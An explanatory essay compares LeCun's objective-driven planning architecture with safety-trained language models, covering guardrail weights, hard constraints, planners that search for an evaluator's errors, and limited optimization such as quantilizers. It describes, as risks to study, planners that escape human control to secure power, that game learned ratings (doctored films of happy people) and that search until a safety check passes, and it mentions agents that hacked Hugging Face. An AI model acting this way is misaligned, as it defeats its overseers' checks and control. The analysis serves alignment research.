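Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants AI systems to optimize an objective every time they act, and expects this to make them safer than today's chatbots. His critics expect the opposite, because a search for the best-rated plan can also find plans that the system rates too highly. Related evidence comes from image generators, which often produced worse pictures when a program optimized a learned score at inference time. Both sides argue mainly from how such systems would work. No published experiment seems to have compared a planner with guardrails in its objective to a safety-trained language model on the same safety test.

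### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun described the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In outline, the system chooses its actions in five steps:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module rates the predicted states with a single number, where lower is better.
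5. The actor changes the actions to reduce the cost, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the search ends.

In a set of slides, LeCun (2023) calls this reasoning and planning as energy minimization.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the cost module as having two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the system or a violation of a hard-coded behavioral constraint. The critic is a trained network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. Guardrails belong in the intrinsic cost, which LeCun wants to protect from all learning so that the system's behavior can't drift.

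A chatbot's safety training adjusts the probabilities of its answers, and the training's effect in an unfamiliar situation depends on how the network generalizes. In an optimizing architecture, a guardrail term enters the calculation for every plan the system considers, familiar or not. A developer who discovers a gap can also add a term without retraining the whole system. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a Paris talk in which LeCun asked for systems that are safe by design and not by fine-tuning. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of airplanes and thinks major harm is extremely unlikely if engineers do their work properly.

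LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which is building world models with a reported $1 billion in initial funding, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In Seoul in October 2026, he acknowledged that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, as Park (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24.

### Logical Intelligence's claims for Kona

Patrick Hillmann, chief strategy officer of Logical Intelligence, makes a related case for the company's energy-based model, Kona, in an interview summarized in TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kona learns from a customer's data, such as examples of stable and unstable molecules, to assign low energy to the desired kind. It then searches for new candidates and returns the one with the lowest energy. Hillmann says this process gives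 deterministic, repeatable results, making Kona suitable for factories, utilities and other critical systems. These are a developer's claims, and the summary includes no test results.

Repeatability makes testing easier. If a program always gives the same answer to the same question, one test shows what that answer will be. A model that samples may fail only once in 1,000 draws, so one test could easily miss the failure. But a repeatable program also repeats its mistakes, as in the earlier example with three kinds of answer, where exact minimization returned the harmful odd string every time. Ordinary language models can also be repeatable, since greedy decoding involves no random draws.

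An energy learned from examples will also be wrong about some molecules, so the candidate with the lowest energy may not be stable. In drug or materials research, a laboratory test would catch the mistake, but a program that controls a power grid may have to act before anyone can check its choice.

Hillmann presents Kona as a complement to language models, which would handle the conversation while Kona makes the critical decisions. The handling of requests for harmful help would still depend on the language model's training, unless Kona's energy function included a term for such requests.

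### Guardrails that a large gain can outweigh

LeCun's cost module produces a single number, so the task and the guardrails share a scale. Suppose a hospital robot chooses the route $y$ that minimizes

$E(y) = T(y) + w\,G(y)$

where $T(y)$ is the length of the route in minutes, $G(y)$ is 1 if the route crosses a ward where robots aren't allowed and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the guardrail. Crossing the ward takes 20 minutes, and going around takes 60. With a weight of 30, crossing costs 50, so the robot crosses. With a weight of 50, crossing costs 70, so the robot goes around. But if a locked door makes the detour take 80 minutes, the robot crosses again. It does so whenever crossing saves more than $w$ minutes.

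A finite weight is enough if the task term has an upper limit. Suppose the robot can always give up, and giving up counts as 100 minutes. Any weight above 100 then keeps it out of the ward, because even an instant crossing would score worse than giving up. An upper limit is harder to guarantee for a system that minimizes its cost over the long run, as LeCun's does. If breaking a rule once saved one minute a day, the 365 minutes saved over a one-year planning horizon would outweigh a single penalty of 100.

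A hard constraint removes the tradeoff. The program minimizes $T(y)$ only over routes with $G(y) = 0$, so no saving can justify crossing the ward. The developer must then decide what happens when no permitted plan exists. Stopping is usually safe for a hospital robot, but not for a car on a motorway. Hard constraints are also difficult to use with gradient descent, because $G$ jumps from 0 to 1 and has no slope to follow. A program can instead generate plans and discard the forbidden ones. A developer who wants gradients may replace the jump with a smooth penalty, but a large enough saving can outweigh that penalty.

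Dai and Du express a rule as an energy that is 0 for everything permitted and a large number $C$ for everything else. The sum of two such energies is 0 only where both rules hold. If at least one plan satisfies both rules, a program that finds the exact minimum obeys both for any positive $C$. A program that samples needs a larger $C$ when there are many ways to break the rules. Suppose one permitted plan has an energy of 0 and a million forbidden plans each have an energy of $C$. Sampling returns a forbidden plan 98% of the time if $C$ is 10, and 0.2% of the time if $C$ is 20.

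### What the cost should contain

Even a constraint that nothing can outweigh protects only against what it describes. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that LeCun's paper leaves the content of the intrinsic cost largely open. LeCun suggests a few drives, including hunger (a low battery), pain, curiosity, a liking for human company and praise, and a dislike of human pain.

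Byrnes objects that drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity would lead a system to choose plans that escape human control. If a low battery raises the cost that the system minimizes, and its world model predicts that people might refuse to recharge it, a plan that secures its own power supply will have a lower cost. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because control over resources helps with almost any long-term goal, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

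The drives concerning people raise a different problem, since nobody knows how to write a formula for joy or suffering. Byrnes works out one way to build them:

1. Human raters watch video from the robot and score each frame on five questions, such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain.
2. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the scores.
3. The developer freezes the network and installs it in the intrinsic cost.

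The frozen network satisfies LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost never change, but its scoring is still learned, so it may misjudge scenes unlike the ones the raters saw. The critic may also misjudge the future cost of unfamiliar plans. The planner's search can include plans that either of them misjudges. In one of Byrnes's examples, a system makes films of happy people and adjusts their textures until the network gives the films an extreme score.

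One commenter replied that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's internal description of a scene as input instead of raw video, which would make texture tricks less of a problem. Byrnes answered that raters would then have to label internal states whose meaning they can't easily see. He also pointed out that the world model keeps learning while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. For example, a guardrail might treat one number in the internal description as the distance to the nearest person. If the world model later learns to store the distance elsewhere, the guardrail will no longer measure it.

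In LeCun's paper, another module, the configurator, can also adjust the intrinsic cost so that the system behaves differently at different times. If the configurator is a trained network, training could lead it to weaken a guardrail, even if the training doesn't change the guardrail directly. A developer could prevent this by putting safety terms where the configurator can't change them.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to Byrnes, proposes an extra module called an Altruism Controller. It would track how much social terms and terms such as power or curiosity usually contribute to a plan's score in each kind of situation. If a situation were new, or if power or curiosity contributed more than usual, the system would plan again at a higher level. The reply concedes that the controller could fail, but notes that RLHF has no guarantee either. If the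 controller were a trained network, a search could exploit its errors too, though a plan would have to get past both the controller and the critic. The reply also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether a plan meets human standards in fields such as ethics, mathematics and psychology. Byrnes answered that he had no idea what code would do this.

LeCun's explanation of recent incidents gives some support to Byrnes's objection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says that such incidents are preventable, that the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were badly designed. Better sandboxes would help with any architecture, but if agents cause harm by doing exactly what people ask, a system that pursues its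 objective more thoroughly needs a more carefully written objective.

### Written rules and trained ratings

These objections don't apply equally to every guardrail. The table gives three examples, with the errors that a planner could exploit in each.

| Guardrail | Example | What a search can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Written limit on an action | The motor never exceeds a set force | Harm that the limit doesn't cover |
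| Written limit on a predicted result | The arm stays 50 cm from people | Gaps in the rule, and errors in perception or prediction |
| Trained rating of a predicted result | People nearby seem content | All of these, and errors in the rating |

LeCun's proposal is most convincing for limits on actions, because a program can check those exactly, however strange the plan is. But his intrinsic cost rates states of the world as estimated by the perception module or predicted by the world model, both trained networks. Even a perfectly written rule about predicted results can still fail if the prediction is wrong.

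Suppose the predicted distance from people has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the planner considers shortcuts that would actually bring the arm to 40 cm from someone. Each shortcut has a 16% chance of appearing to keep the required 50 cm. Among 1,000 shortcuts with independent errors, at least one will almost certainly pass. Requiring a predicted distance of 80 cm reduces the chance that any of the 1,000 passes to 3%, but with 100,000 shortcuts it rises to 96%. Similar plans tend to share errors, so real searches get fewer independent chances. The robot can also rely less on long predictions by carrying out only the first moment of its plan, then looking again and replanning.

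The comparison with airplanes has a weakness. A planner that minimizes a flawed objective concentrates on the places where the objective is wrong, while the weather and wear that engineers test aircraft against aren't directed at the weakest part of the wing.

Most of a chatbot's guardrails would be ratings learned from data, because a developer can write an exact rule against spending more than $100 but not against helping someone cause harm. The harm term would probably be a network trained on labelled examples much like those in refusal training, and it could share many of the same gaps. It would still have practical advantages, since it runs on every answer and the developer can replace it separately. But LeCun also favors open-source AI, and anyone who runs the software on their own computer can delete a term from the objective.

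### Searching for an evaluator's mistakes

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected more broadly to systems in which one part proposes plans, another part grades them, and the proposer tries only to get the highest grade. Any realistic grader overrates some plans. With enough options, the search reaches the most overrated ones and selects them because of the error. Turner argues that a simple goal doesn't avoid this problem, since even a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce makes such errors.

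Turner illustrates the point with two children. One values working hard, and the other values only a high rating from their mother for working hard. At first they behave alike, but as the second child gets cleverer, he finds ways to get the rating without the work. Turner therefore recommends building systems that pursue the goal itself rather than a high evaluation. Such systems are harder to design, because a program still needs some way to choose between plans.

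The amount of harm depends on how hard the system searches and what kind of errors the grader makes. Turner accepts that choosing among three options seldom leads to disaster. Small random errors make selection less useful but not harmful, as in the best-of-N experiments. Serious harm requires the grader to overrate some plans by more than good plans differ in value. The energy function that Chen and colleagues trained on Sudoku shows that a learned evaluator can withstand a long search, but they had about a million training puzzles with exact solutions. A planner that can take almost any action in the real world will not have comparable training data.

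In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes applies the argument to several companies, including AMI Labs. He exempts today's language models because he thinks they mostly choose outputs by imitating human text. That exemption weakens as developers add more search at inference time. The model's distribution still largely determines what a user can receive with best-of-16, but less so with a search over many thousands of answers.

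One reply to Turner is that people can correct the grader whenever it overrates a plan. This works if they notice the mistake before the plan does serious damage. Byrnes grants that developers have long fixed such systems by patching one exploit after another, but expects this to fail once a system can anticipate and evade the corrections. The Go experiments are a milder warning about patching, since retraining nearly eliminated each known attack but new attackers still found others.

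Another reply is that a system that searches less will lose to competitors that search more. Turner answers that a system wastes computation by searching for its own evaluation errors. Both can be true at different levels of search. In the three-answer example, the untuned model did better with 16 candidates than with one, but much worse with 10,000 than with 16.

A system can also search hard on a narrow problem, such as the shortest route between two rooms, without searching for the plan that scores highest on its overall evaluation. Errors in the route planner may waste time, but they don't let the planner exploit the system's judgement of what is good for people.

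*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model when it is optimized against the helper's output than when its goal is largely independent of that output. This favors keeping at least one safety check out of the objective and applying it to the finished plan. If the plan fails the check, the system should stop or ask a person. If it instead keeps proposing plans until one passes, it is searching against the check, and even a check that rarely misses a bad plan is likely to miss one over enough attempts.

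### Limited optimization

Several designs keep some of the benefit of search while limiting how far it can go. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans, such as the plans that a model trained on human behavior would propose. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top share $q$. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so

$P_{\text{quantilizer}}(\text{harm}) \le \frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{harm})}{q}$

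whatever mistakes the score contains. If one base plan in 100,000 is harmful and $q$ is 1%, the risk is at most one in 1,000, even if the score ranks every harmful plan first. Sriraman and Block's version of best-of-N comes with nearly the same guarantee. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee, because a sufficiently large error in the score can outweigh it.

The limit applies to good plans as well. A brilliant plan that appears once in a million base draws has only a one in 10,000 chance of selection. The risk also adds up over repeated decisions, as it does over repeated draws from a chatbot. The guarantee nearly disappears if the program applies the rule separately to each step of a plan. With $q$ at 1% and ten steps, a particular sequence could become up to $100^{10}$ times as likely.

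Turner doubts that anyone can choose a suitable base distribution and cutoff. If the base consists of random actions, nearly all of its plans achieve nothing, and the few that score well may not be safe. This is less of a problem for text, because a safety-trained language model mostly produces useful answers and seldom harmful ones. A robot would first need a good model of ordinary behavior to use as its base.

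Early stopping is simpler. The program stops after a few steps of descent, or as soon as it finds a plan with a good enough score. A short descent that starts from a familiar plan will usually stay near it, where the learned cost is more reliable. But a score threshold alone offers little protection, because overrated plans pass it too.

A pessimistic score lowers the rating of plans the system is uncertain about. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues is similarly cautious because it limits the weight of high scores. A simple pessimistic score subtracts a multiple $k$ of the system's uncertainty from each plan's estimated value. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimated value of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and an unfamiliar plan has an estimated value of 14 with an uncertainty of 4. With $k = 2$, the familiar plan scores 8 and the unfamiliar plan scores 6. This method fails if the system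 is confident about a plan it has misjudged, which can happen because the uncertainty estimate also comes from a trained network.

Byrnes makes a more practical objection to penalties for unfamiliar plans. Developers want planners to come up with new ideas, so he expects them to reduce the penalty whenever the results are disappointing. In the example, reducing $k$ from 2 to 1 is enough for the unfamiliar plan to win 10 to 9.
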